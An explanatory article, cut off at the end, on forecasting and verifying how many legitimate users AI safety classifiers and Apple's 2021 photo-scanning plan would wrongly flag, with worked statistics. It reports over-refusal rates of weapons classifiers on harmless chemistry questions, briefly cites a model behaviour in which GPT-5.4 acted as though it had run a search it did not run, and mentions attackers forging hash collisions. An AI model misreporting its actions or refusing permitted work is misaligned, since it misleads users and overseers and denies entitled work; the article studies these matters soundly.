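# Forecasting and verifying how many legitimate users a safety measure will affect

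## What is counted and how it is predicted before release

Safety measures in AI products also affect some people who are doing nothing wrong. A filter may block their requests, a restriction may move their accounts to a weaker model, and an identity check may lock them out until they submit a document. Before release, developers therefore usually estimate how much ordinary use a measure will affect, and often publish the estimate as a single percentage. Outsiders can judge that percentage only if they know what it counts and how the developer estimated it.

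Anthropic published one such figure in June 2026, when it released its language model Claude Fable 5. Separate automated systems, called safety classifiers, check for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier detects one of these, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which is called a fallback. Anthropic warned that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, but wrote that they trigger, on average, "in less than 5% of sessions".

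So at least 95 sessions in 100 should pass without a fallback. The announcement does not give the share of the remaining sessions that are harmless, or how many different people they come from. Readers cannot tell from it whether a typical Fable 5 user would meet a fallback once a year or once a week.

### Three different rates

Here, a flag is any decision to block, reroute or challenge something. The flag rate is the share of all use, harmful and harmless, that the measure flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless use that it flags. The benign share of flags is the fraction of flags that fall on harmless use.

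Counts in *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening, show how far these can diverge. The experiment gave several language models 200 sequences, 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign, and recorded each refusal. The refusals came from the models themselves, but the arithmetic is the same as for a separate classifier. The last row of the table is hypothetical and applies the second model's refusal rates to 100,000 requests, of which only 100 are harmful.

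| | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Flag rate | False positive rate | Benign share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 47.0% | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 44.5% | 18% | 20% |
| Opus 4.8's rates, harm rare (invented) | 71 of 100 | 17,982 of 99,900 | 18.1% | 18% | 99.6% |

The two models have nearly the same flag rate, but Sonnet 5 refused twice as many harmless items. In the invented row, the model treats each kind of item exactly as before, but the benign share of flags rises from a fifth to almost all because there is so little harmful use to flag.

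The relation between the rates is simple enough to write down. If a share h of all use is harmful, and the measure flags a share t of the harmful use and a share f of the harmless use, then

flag rate = h × t + (1 − h) × f.

A published flag rate puts a ceiling on the false positive rate if harmful use is rare. Suppose 1% of Fable 5 sessions were harmful and the classifiers flagged exactly 5% of all sessions. The false positive rate could be no higher than about 5.05%. At least four in five flags would have fallen on harmless sessions, because harmful sessions could account for at most one of the five percentage points. Both results depend on the assumed 1%. Anthropic's announcement contains no estimate of the share of sessions that were harmful.

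When nearly all traffic is harmless, researchers tend to use "flag rate", "refusal rate" and "false-positive rate" interchangeably. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on classifiers against weapons-related requests, defines the flag rate as "the proportion of queries refused" and elsewhere treats the same kind of figure as a refusal rate and as a measure of false positives. This matters little for a filter that flags one request in two thousand, but it matters more for a filter on cybersecurity or biology, where a larger share of the flagged use may be of the kind the developer wants to stop.

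The count also depends on who decides what is harmless. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the scope of the classifier's rules. Virology, toxicology and molecular design fall inside the scope because the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. A vaccine researcher who loses access to Fable 5 for a virology question is a legitimate user, but by that definition the classifier has worked correctly. Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that it considers very likely benign, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Flags in the margin are false positives that Anthropic chose to have. A count of legitimate users affected should include both the people blocked by the margin and those like the vaccine researcher.

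Anthropic evidently tracks false positives by subject. One of its support pages lists biology among the categories where Anthropic's "false positive rates are lowest as of September 2026". The passage does not give the rates.

### Requests, sessions and people

Anthropic's launch figure is a percentage of sessions. Other developers publish percentages of requests, users or organizations. The choice of unit can change the figure by a factor of about 100, even if the classifier stays the same.

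Suppose a classifier flags each request independently with probability p. One request gets through with probability 1 − p, and n requests in a row all get through with probability (1 − p)^n. A user who sends n requests therefore meets at least one flag with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of p = 0.05% on real traffic. At that rate, a user who sends 200 requests a week has a 1 − 0.9995^200, or about 9.5%, chance of at least one flag that week. Over four weeks and 800 requests, the chance rises to about 33%. If each session has 20 requests, about 1% of the user's sessions contain a flag. A developer could therefore truthfully say that the filter affects 0.05% of requests, about 1% of sessions, about a tenth of such users each week, or about a third of them every four weeks.

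The same calculation applies to the Fable 5 figure. If exactly 5% of sessions have a fallback and flags occur independently, someone who opens ten sessions a week has a 40% chance of at least one fallback that week.

Independence is the weak assumption, since people return to the same subjects. Suppose 1,000 users send 200 requests each and the classifier flags 0.05% of them, or about 100 requests. If the flags fall independently, about 95 different people receive them, which is the 9.5% from before, and for most of them the filter is a minor nuisance. But the same 100 flags could fall on 5 people who receive 20 each. Those five would have one request in ten interrupted and may well give up on the product, while the other 995 would never notice the filter. The flag rate is the same in both cases, and so is the false positive rate if all the requests were harmless. The rate per request therefore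 shows only that at most 100 people are affected, one for each flag. Narrowing that down requires a count of flags per user.

When a filter targets a particular subject, its flags in practice are probably closer to the clustered case. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, reports a test of a classifier against chemical-weapons requests. Refusals rose slightly over general traffic and more noticeably among chemistry-related queries. Most people send hardly any such queries, but a chemistry teacher sends many.

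### Four ways to predict the figure

The easiest forecast to make uses a test set of harmless prompts. A developer collects prompts, has people or another model confirm that they are harmless, and counts how many the classifier flags. Because the prompts are already labeled harmless, the share flagged is the classifier's false positive rate on that set. The developer can include any subjects it worries about, and outsiders can repeat the test if the developer publishes the prompts.

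Developers also use test sets to choose a classifier's threshold, the score above which it flags a request or answer. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. They allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on longer conversations from WildChat (a public collection of real chats with older OpenAI models), a false-positive rate of at most 5% on single WildChat questions, and at most 5 percentage points of extra false positives on another test set, OR-Bench.

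A test set lacks the mix of questions that real users ask, and nobody can tell from the set alone what that mix is, so a rate measured on it applies only to the set. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the real requests to a released product, one system refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The test set therefore overestimated the rates by factors of about 1.4 and 2.6. With a different product or different users, it could underestimate them.

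Replaying stored traffic lets a developer test a new classifier on a realistic mix of requests. The developer draws a random sample of past conversations, removes identifying details, runs the classifier over the sample and counts the conversations it flags. Sharma and colleagues did this with 5,000 conversations from free and paying individual users of Claude.ai, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. Because stored conversations are not labelled as harmful or harmless, replay initially gives only a flag rate or, as here, a rise in refusals. To estimate a false positive rate, someone has to read a sample of the flagged conversations and decide which were harmless.

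A stored record is also incomplete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which treats replay as a way to test how software assigns work to AI agents, notes that "Historical replay also preserves historical selection." The record omits work that an earlier system rejected before it entered the queue, and a change in how a system routes requests can change which tasks people submit. For example, if someone stopped asking a chatbot toxicology questions after learning last year that it refuses them, the questions they would otherwise have asked since then are missing from the record used to test a new classifier.

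The best evidence on how well replay predicts comes from a related problem, forecasting how often a new model will misbehave, for instance by inventing facts or producing forbidden content. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut stored ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next answer, and used an automated grader to count misbehaviour in 20 categories. After release, they ran the same grader over real traffic and compared the results. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and four models. It measures model misbehaviour rather than filter errors, but the forecasting step is much the same.

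OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The worst forecasts were much less accurate. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Across the 20 categories for that model, the forecast was too low in 12, too high in 7 and exact in 1, which is too even a split to prove a general bias.

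Replay did about as well overall as a much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model, scoring better in 11 of the 20 categories. Its advantage was larger among the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it was closer in 8. Those categories are the relevant ones for a new safety measure, which has no previous rate to copy.

Williams and colleagues also separated two causes of error: users' conversations change between the sample and the release, and the replay machinery does not behave quite like the live product. The second accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that how much replay error affects a safety classifier's forecast depends on what the classifier reads. A classifier that reads only users' requests can run over stored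 requests as they are. For one that reads answers, the new model must first write new answers, so every difference between the replay machinery and the product carries over into the forecast.

Williams and colleagues' sample excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. Many professionals fall into these categories, so a forecast of a filter's effects based on the same sample would provide little information about them.

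In shadow mode, the new classifier reads live traffic and its decisions are recorded but not acted on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same practice for programs that control computer networks, calls it shadow validation, and recommends continuing it until the measured risk is stable across different traffic conditions. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifier this way on traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and obtained the 0.05% figure used above. Unlike replay, shadow mode uses current traffic and lets the developer see how the rate changes from day to day.

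Users don't notice a classifier running in shadow mode, so they don't react to it. In real use, a person whose request is blocked may rephrase it three times and collect three more flags, or may leave, and attackers change their methods. In shadow mode, a conversation that would have ended at the first flag continues, and whether its later flags should count depends on the definition used. Shadow mode is also limited when the classifier is released together with a new model, because live traffic still goes to the old one.

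A developer can see how users react to a measure only by switching it on for some of them. In a staged release, often called a canary, the developer applies the new measure to a small random group of users, leaves everyone else as before, and compares the two groups over some weeks on flags, repeated attempts, complaints and departures. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), on AI systems for businesses, gives the example of a canary on ten percent of live traffic, with automatic withdrawal if the results get worse. It recommends this step after testing on a test set because a change can score well on selected examples and fail on the long tail of real documents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls for evidence from shadow mode and from a canary before a new policy gains wider authority.

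The random assignment has to be by user. If the developer instead sends a random tenth of all requests through the new filter, a person who makes 200 requests a week has only about 20 of them checked, and their chance of being flagged that week drops from 9.5% to 1%. The test would still measure the rate per request correctly, but it would greatly underestimate how many users will be flagged. Even a group assigned by user includes only people who already use the product, so it leaves out those the launch will attract. A group small enough to limit the damage may also be too small to include the few specialists who will get most of the flags.

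### How much a sample can establish

Flags on harmless use are rare, so estimating their rate precisely requires a large sample. If a share p of n independently drawn conversations receives a flag, the standard error of that share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side.

The sample of Sharma and colleagues had 19 flags in 5,000 conversations, a rate of 0.38%. Treated as a simple proportion, this rate has a standard error of 0.09 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 0.55%. The relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of flags, so it is about 23% with 19 flags and 10% with 100. At a true rate of 0.05%, collecting 100 flags would take about 200,000 conversations. A sample of 5,000 would typically yield two or three flags, and about one such sample in twelve would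 yield none.

If the true flag rate is p, the chance of seeing no flags in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest rate still compatible with seeing no flags. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this exact limit for small medical trials. For samples above about 30, it is very close to 3/n.

If a developer runs a classifier over 300 harmless prompts and gets no flags, the true false positive rate on prompts of that kind could still be 1%. At that rate, if flags are independent, 87% of users who send 200 such prompts a week would be flagged at least once that week. To rule out a rate as high as 0.05%, the developer would need about 6,000 harmless prompts without a flag.

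*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical studies, also recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both questions apply to safety measures too. A developer that counts only appeals will miss affected users who left without appealing. The rule also holds within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for age groups and sexes in drug safety. If a sample of 5,000 conversations includes 50 from biology students, and the measure flags none of those 50, the flag rate for biology students could still be about 6%.

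Very rare events may not appear even in large samples. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues required at least ten occurrences among roughly 700,000 conversations to be confident of noticing a new kind of misbehaviour, which put the threshold at about 1 in 35,000.

All of these formulas assume independent draws, and clustering undermines that assumption too. If 100 flags in a sample come from 5 people, the effective sample size is closer to 5 than to 100, and the estimate's relative error is nearer 45% than 10%. A developer can allow for this by counting users instead of requests. Change over time is harder to allow for. Williams and colleagues found that, within the life of a single model, rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than between one model and its successor, though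 updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A standard error computed from one week's traffic doesn't include that variation, however large the sample.

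## Apple's photo scanning plan of 2021

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones and iPads would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, with a list of known child sexual abuse images. If an account had enough matches, an Apple employee would review them and, if they did show child sexual abuse, close the account and report the user to a child safety organization. A mistake could therefore do far more harm than a chatbot's refusal to answer. Apple publicly put the chance of wrongly identifying any given account at less than one in a trillion per year, a figure quoted by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026).

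The unit here is the account. Apple had more than 1.5 billion users at the time, according to *neuralhash collisions* (2021), a blog post by Brad Dwyer, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow. Even if all of them had stored photos in iCloud, a rate of one in a trillion per year would mean one wrongly flagged account about every 670 years.

About a week after the announcement, Apple explained the reasoning behind the figure in its *Security Threat Model Review* (2021), which MacRumors covered on 13 August in *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). The review gave Apple's test results, assumed error rate and threshold, which was enough for outsiders to redo much of the calculation.

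### How the matching worked

A neural network called NeuralHash takes a series of measurements of a photo. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021), the software keeps one bit for each measurement. The resulting 96 bits are the photo's code. A resized, cropped or recompressed copy should get the same code as the original, and a different picture should get a different one. Two different pictures with the same code are called a collision. A collision between a picture on the list of abuse images and somebody's holiday photo is a false match.

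Apple did not have the abuse images, so it relied on child safety organizations, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, for the images' codes. It planned to keep only codes that at least two organizations under different governments had submitted independently. Each device would store an encrypted list of these codes and attach to every uploaded photo an encrypted "safety voucher" recording whether the photo matched. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* describes the cryptography that would keep Apple from reading the vouchers until an account crossed a threshold number of matches.

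Apple expected to set that threshold at 30. Above it, the servers could open the matching vouchers, which each held a reduced version of the photo, such as a low-resolution copy. A separate, private hash function would compare these copies with the known images again, and a human reviewer would make the final decision. The one-in-a-trillion figure covers only the threshold step. The later checks would have made a wrongful report even less likely, but reviewers might already have looked at a wrongly flagged user's private photos.

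### From three false matches to one in a trillion

Apple ran NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and compared the codes with those from NCMEC's collection. It found three false matches. In a separate test on about 500,000 images of adult pornography, it found none.

For the threshold calculation, Apple assumed a higher rate of one false match per million photos. It described this margin as two orders of magnitude, although one in a million is only 33 times three in 100 million. The margin still covers the sampling error. With three false matches, the 95% interval for the true rate on such photos is about 0.6 to 8.8 per 100 million, and the assumed rate is 11 times the upper end. The pornography test provides much weaker support for the assumed rate. By the 3/n rule, zero matches in 500,000 images rule out only rates above about six in a million, which is six times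 Apple's assumed worst case.

Getting from photos to accounts takes one more step. Suppose a library contains N harmless photos, and each has a chance p of a false match, independently of the others. The number of false matches then closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = N × p, and the probability of exactly k false matches is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Adding up these terms from k = 30 gives the chance that an innocent account reaches the threshold. Apple did this for a hypothetical library larger than any in iCloud, but did not publish its size. The technical blog post *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, from Educated Guesswork, points out that readers could work out the size from the other numbers, but does not calculate it. If p is one in a million, the library would hold about 5.8 million photos.

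| Photos in the library | Expected false matches | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 3 in 10^63 |
| 1 million | 1 | about 1.4 in 10^33 |
| 5.8 million | 5.8 | about 1 in a trillion |
| 10 million | 10 | about 1 in 4 million |

Few people have close to 5.8 million photos. For someone with 100,000, a threshold of 8 would have met Apple's target of one in a trillion. With the threshold at 30, the error rate per photo could have been 58 times the assumed rate before that person's risk reached the target. Educated Guesswork called the procedure fairly reasonable as long as nobody was trying to cause false matches.

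### Photos that resemble each other

The tiny numbers in the table come from multiplying small probabilities together 30 times, which is valid only if the false matches are independent. One person's photos are not independent. People take ten pictures of the same birthday cake, and if one happens to share a code with a listed image, the other nine may too. Flags cluster in a photo library for much the same reason they cluster among chatbot users who keep returning to one subject.

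The privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis wrote in a comment collected in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) that Apple's system removed duplicates but counted the shots in a burst as different photos. One false match could therefore turn into several unless Apple had built in a defence.

Correlation between false matches could make an account much more likely to reach 30 of them. Suppose a library of 100,000 photos consists of 10,000 groups of ten, and the photos in each group either all match or all fail to match. Each photo still has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, so the expected number of falsely matching groups is 0.01. Three such groups are enough to reach 30, and the chance of three or more is about 0.01^3 / 6, or 1 in 6 million, compared with 3 in 10^63 for independent photos. If the groups had 30 photos each, one would be enough, and the chance would be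 about 1 in 300.

Real libraries are less extreme, partly because NeuralHash is worse at recognizing similar pictures than the example assumes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested it on a collection of celebrity portraits with at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, and it gave about two thirds of these a different code from their counterparts. This would let many abuse images go undetected, but it would also break up some of the unlucky groups of similar pictures. The true risk for an ordinary library therefore lies somewhere between the two calculations, which differ by more than 50 orders of magnitude.

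Both tests in Apple's review counted matches per photo, so a larger sample of unrelated photos would not narrow that gap. Apple would have had to run NeuralHash on complete libraries and count the false matches in each one.

### What outsiders found

On 18 August, five days after the review came out, a developer using the name Asuhariet Yvgar published a working copy of NeuralHash, rebuilt from code in iOS 14.3. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that another user produced a collision soon afterwards. According to another post on Educated Guesswork, Cory Cornelius made one colliding pair, and such a result was unsurprising.

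The forecast's probability was calculated for ordinary photos, so it does not apply to pictures that somebody has made to match. These deliberate collisions are also little evidence of how often accidental ones happen. Apple replied that the published code was a generic version, not the final one, and that the private check on its servers and the human reviewers would catch such images. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher, thought an attacker could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers. To frame someone, an attacker would have needed codes from the secret list and more than 30 colliding images, and would still have had to fool a human reviewer.

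The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that the server-side check had been part of the original design, because the first specification did not mention it. Apple had at least described the check in the review of 13 August, before anyone published a collision.

Dwyer tested the error rate more directly by searching for natural collisions, which are matches between pictures that nobody had altered to make them match. Roboflow ran the extracted network on 1.43 million images from ImageNet, a public collection used in computer-vision research. Excluding exact duplicate files, Dwyer found 595 collisions. Nearly all were correct matches between versions of the same picture, such as copies with a different size or watermark. Only two were between different pictures, with a nail matching a ski and a hatchet matching a nematode worm.

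The collection contains about 1.02 trillion distinct pairs of images (Dwyer's figure of 2 trillion counts each pair twice), so roughly two pairs in a trillion collided. Apple's rate was per photo, and each photo is compared with every entry on the list, so Apple's false match rate is about the rate per pair multiplied by the length of the list. At Dwyer's rate, a list of about 15,000 images would produce Apple's three false matches in 100 million photos. A list of a million images would produce two per million, twice the rate Apple had assumed as its worst case. Dwyer did not know how long the list was. He considered Apple's result plausible and wrote that NeuralHash had performed better than he expected.

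Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later ran a similar test with a copy of the network from a newer iPhone. They found 12 natural collisions between different pictures among 202,599 portraits of celebrities, and none among the same number of pictures without people. Twelve collisions among about 20 billion pairs is roughly 300 times the rate in ImageNet. They describe these as the first exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, but Dwyer had already found two. Apple told them it had reproduced all their results.

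An average over 100 million photos could therefore be far too low for someone who mostly photographs people. Lewis had already warned in *Revisiting First Impressions* (2021) that NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of image alike. As a pessimistic example, suppose the list had 100,000 entries and a user's photos collided with them as often as the portraits collided with each other. The error rate would be nearly 60 per million photos, and the risk would reach one in a trillion for a library of about 100,000 photos, even if errors were independent. This probably overstates the danger, because the portraits mostly show faces from the front and resemble each other more than family photos resemble the images on the list.

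Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also conclude that large-scale use would probably flag a substantial number of innocent users, but their collision rates don't establish that. They estimate, for example, that about 5% of portraits in a set of 100 million would share a code with another portrait in the set. Apple, however, would have compared each photo only with its list, and would have flagged an account only after 30 matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that the threshold and later checks could greatly reduce errors, but they don't calculate a rate per account.

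### What remained unverifiable

Outsiders could check Apple's arithmetic as soon as the review appeared, and once Yvgar had published the network, they could test it on any pictures they liked. But they could not repeat the test behind the forecast. Apple had not disclosed what kinds of photos were among the 100 million or how many images it had compared them with, and Lewis objected that nobody could judge the false match rate without knowing both. Outsiders also could not check the size of the largest iCloud library, the server-side hash or the accuracy of the human reviewers.

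Apple's plan let an outside auditor confirm that the list contained only codes from the participating organizations, and let users confirm that their device carried the published list. These checks addressed the fear that a government might add other images to the list, but they would not have revealed the error rate. Users could not have counted false matches either, because the system gave them no direct feedback on whether a photo had matched, as Pinkas notes in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*.

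Apple would have had much the same difficulty. It reserved the right to change the threshold after "continued empirical evaluation" of false positive rates, but its cryptography prevented it from counting matches in accounts below the threshold, where almost all false matches would have occurred. This protected users' privacy but left Apple without the production data that could have shown whether one in a million was a safe assumption, so it would have had to keep relying on test sets.

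The forecast was never tested in real use, because Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security and announced its cancellation in December 2022. Even a launch could not have confirmed the figure within anyone's lifetime. If 1.5 billion accounts had gone a year without a wrong flag, the 3/n rule would have shown only that the yearly rate was below about 1 in 500 million, which is 2,000 times the rate Apple claimed. But a single confirmed wrong flag in that year would have been strong evidence against the claim.

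## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Unlike Apple with its photo scanning, Anthropic has run its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters against requests for help with weapons, on real conversations since the earliest version. Its papers of January 2025 and January 2026 contain seven refusal figures for real traffic, from about 44% down to 0.036%. The filters clearly improved over that year, but it is hard to work out by how much because the figures cover different subjects and count different things.

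### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" lists, in ordinary language, what a classifier should allow and block. Sharma and colleagues published both lists from the one they used for chemical weapons. The blocked list covers acquiring, producing and dispersing Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The allowed list includes school chemistry, perfume and batteries, as well as making a fake ID, which is harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons.

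A language model without the usual safety training writes requests and answers for the entries on the list. Anthropic translates and rephrases these examples for variety, and adds harmless requests written by contractors. It then trains a language model to distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones. In the 2025 system, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

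The allowed half of the constitution does much to keep false positives down. With the limits on false positives fixed, adding examples from the allowed half improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues also reduced false positives by noting which harmless subjects a classifier refused too often, adding them to the list and retraining, though this method corrects only mistakes that somebody has noticed. The harmless examples came from models and contractors, not from Claude's users, and Cunningham and colleagues later suggested that training data closer to production traffic might improve the classifiers.

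### From 44% to 0.38 points

The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic built it and set its thresholds to withstand paid testers who tried to break it. It refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Unless a large share of Claude.ai users were asking about weapons, nearly all of those refusals were false positives. Sharma and colleagues called the rate impractical.

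They then lengthened the list of allowed subjects, reset the thresholds and made the training examples more varied. A revised system for the original subjects had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. The paper's abstract instead reports 0.38 percentage points, for classifiers that cover only chemical weapons. That figure is an increase over the model's own refusal rate, and the paper does not make clear whether the 1.74% includes the model's own refusals. Using 0.38 points to estimate the increase in refusals from blocking all four kinds of weapon could therefore give a figure too low by a factor of up to 4.6.

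Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38-point increase by replaying 5,000 conversations and comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate with and without the classifiers. The text gives only the increase, but a chart shows the rate without the classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues' description of the test also does not explain how they recognized a refusal. A block by a classifier is easy to count because the system records it. But a model can also decline in its own words or answer half the question, and then somebody has to decide whether that was a refusal. For their tests with attacks, they gave this decision to another language model, and they may have done the same here.

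### What 19 extra refusals can show

In its post about the first paper, Anthropic described the rise of 19 refusals as not statistically significant. This does not show that the classifiers had no effect on ordinary users.

Suppose the model alone refused 2% of conversations, or 100, and the model with classifiers refused 119. (The 2% is invented.) If these were two separate samples of 5,000, the standard error of the difference would be

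√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n is 5,000. This comes to 0.29 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the rise runs from about −0.2 to +0.95 points. The interval contains zero, and for that reason the rise is not statistically significant. But it also contains 0.95, which would mean 48 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, two and a half times the published number. A test this small cannot tell those possibilities apart.

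The same formula gives a lower bound for the missing baseline. If Anthropic used this test, the model alone must have refused at least about 38 of the 5,000 conversations (0.76%), because a rise of 19 from a lower baseline would have been significant.

Treating the two results as separate samples loses information, however, because both systems were tested on the same conversations. The classifiers can block an answer, but they cannot make the model answer something it would have refused. If Sharma and colleagues kept the model's answers fixed, each of the 19 was a conversation that was answered without the classifiers and blocked with them. The true rise then cannot be zero, and its interval is the 0.2 to 0.55 points calculated earlier for a simple proportion.

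Alternatively, the model may have written new answers for the second run, so its own refusals would vary by chance. For example, 60 conversations might have become refusals while 41 stopped being refusals, which again gives a net rise of 19. The interval would then be roughly −0.01 to 0.77 points. Publishing the two counts separately would have shown which calculation applies.

A rise of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate means 3,800 more refusals a day on a service with a million daily conversations, whether or not the rise is statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

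### Chemistry questions

Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude alone refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4% (95% interval roughly 2.3% to 4.5%). That is about nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic, a difference too large to be chance. The researchers describe these conversations as benign, but they used a prompt that selected only for chemistry as a topic, so a few of the blocks may have been justified.

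The exam questions are a clearer test of false positives because they are published and plainly not requests for help with weapons. The false positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder graduate-level set. If flags were independent, a user who asked ten GPQA-style questions would have a 95% chance of being blocked at least once.

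Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited grasp of advanced chemistry. Their experiment partly supports this, since larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the exam questions than smaller ones at the same level of robustness. Still, no one could have predicted a chemist's experience of the 2025 system from the figure of 0.38 points.

Chemistry probably does not explain the whole rise in refusals in general traffic. If chemistry conversations on Claude.ai were blocked at the WildChat rate of 3.4%, they would have to make up 11% of all conversations to produce a rise of 0.38 points. Some of the 19 extra refusals may have occurred because Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, which could affect cipher hobbyists with no interest in chemistry.

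### A second look before a refusal

The 2026 paper, by Cunningham and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares four systems. The "last generation" has separate classifiers for requests and answers. An "exchange classifier" replaces them with one that reads the answer together with the conversation before it. The "two-stage" version adds a first-stage classifier that uses little compute, and the final production version reduces that stage's compute further.

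| System | Added computing cost (last generation = 100) | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the language model produces internally while it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already produces those numbers. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the stronger classifier at 45%.

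A suspicious score from the probe therefore leads to a second check, not directly to a refusal, so the probe can be oversensitive without users noticing. In the trial on production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, and the system refused 0.05% of all exchanges. If the system had refused every exchange the probe flagged at that threshold, users would have seen about 110 times as many refusals.

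A second check helps only if the second classifier makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and an external classifier agreed less than the scores of two external classifiers did. They measured this on attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about mistakes on harmless requests.

The researchers also had to stop isolated words from setting off the probe. It scores an answer continuously, so a long harmless answer has many chances to cross the threshold, and a single crossing would block the rest of the answer. During training, they averaged the score over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) so that only a sustained run of suspicious text would count. In use, the system also keeps a running average.

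The table suggests that the two-stage design mostly saved money. Refusals had already fallen by about half, from 0.073% to 0.038%, with the single exchange classifier. Adding the first stage barely changed them, but Cunningham and colleagues updated the classifiers at the same time, so the first stage's separate effect is unknown. The production version refused about a third more often than the exchange classifier, but it was about 40 times cheaper, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses per thousand attempts.

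Scientists may have fared worse than other users. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. They give no number, and their comparison of the four systems has no separate rate for chemistry or biology. The stronger classifier may correct many of those flags, but the probe still supplies more than half of the final score.

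### What the 0.05% measures

The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. According to the paper's main text, the production version ran in shadow mode. But according to the caption of the chart comparing the four systems, the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, when users could already react to the filter.

If the caption is right about the other three systems, they may have been measured in different weeks, with different users and subjects. Part of the difference between 0.036% and 0.050% could then come from a change in traffic. Cunningham and colleagues do not report the number of queries or flags, so readers cannot calculate the sampling error.

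Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post about the second paper, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries". The paper defines this figure as the share of all queries refused and mentions no manual review of the flagged queries. At that rate, 100,000 queries would produce 50 flags. If 10 of those were real attempts to get help with weapons, the false positive rate would be 0.04%. If all 50 were, it would be zero. The post's wording therefore probably overstates the false positive rate slightly, to Anthropic's disadvantage, but anywhere from none to all of the flagged queries could have been harmless.

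The same post describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, a comparison with the 0.38 points of 2025. The two numbers are poorly matched:

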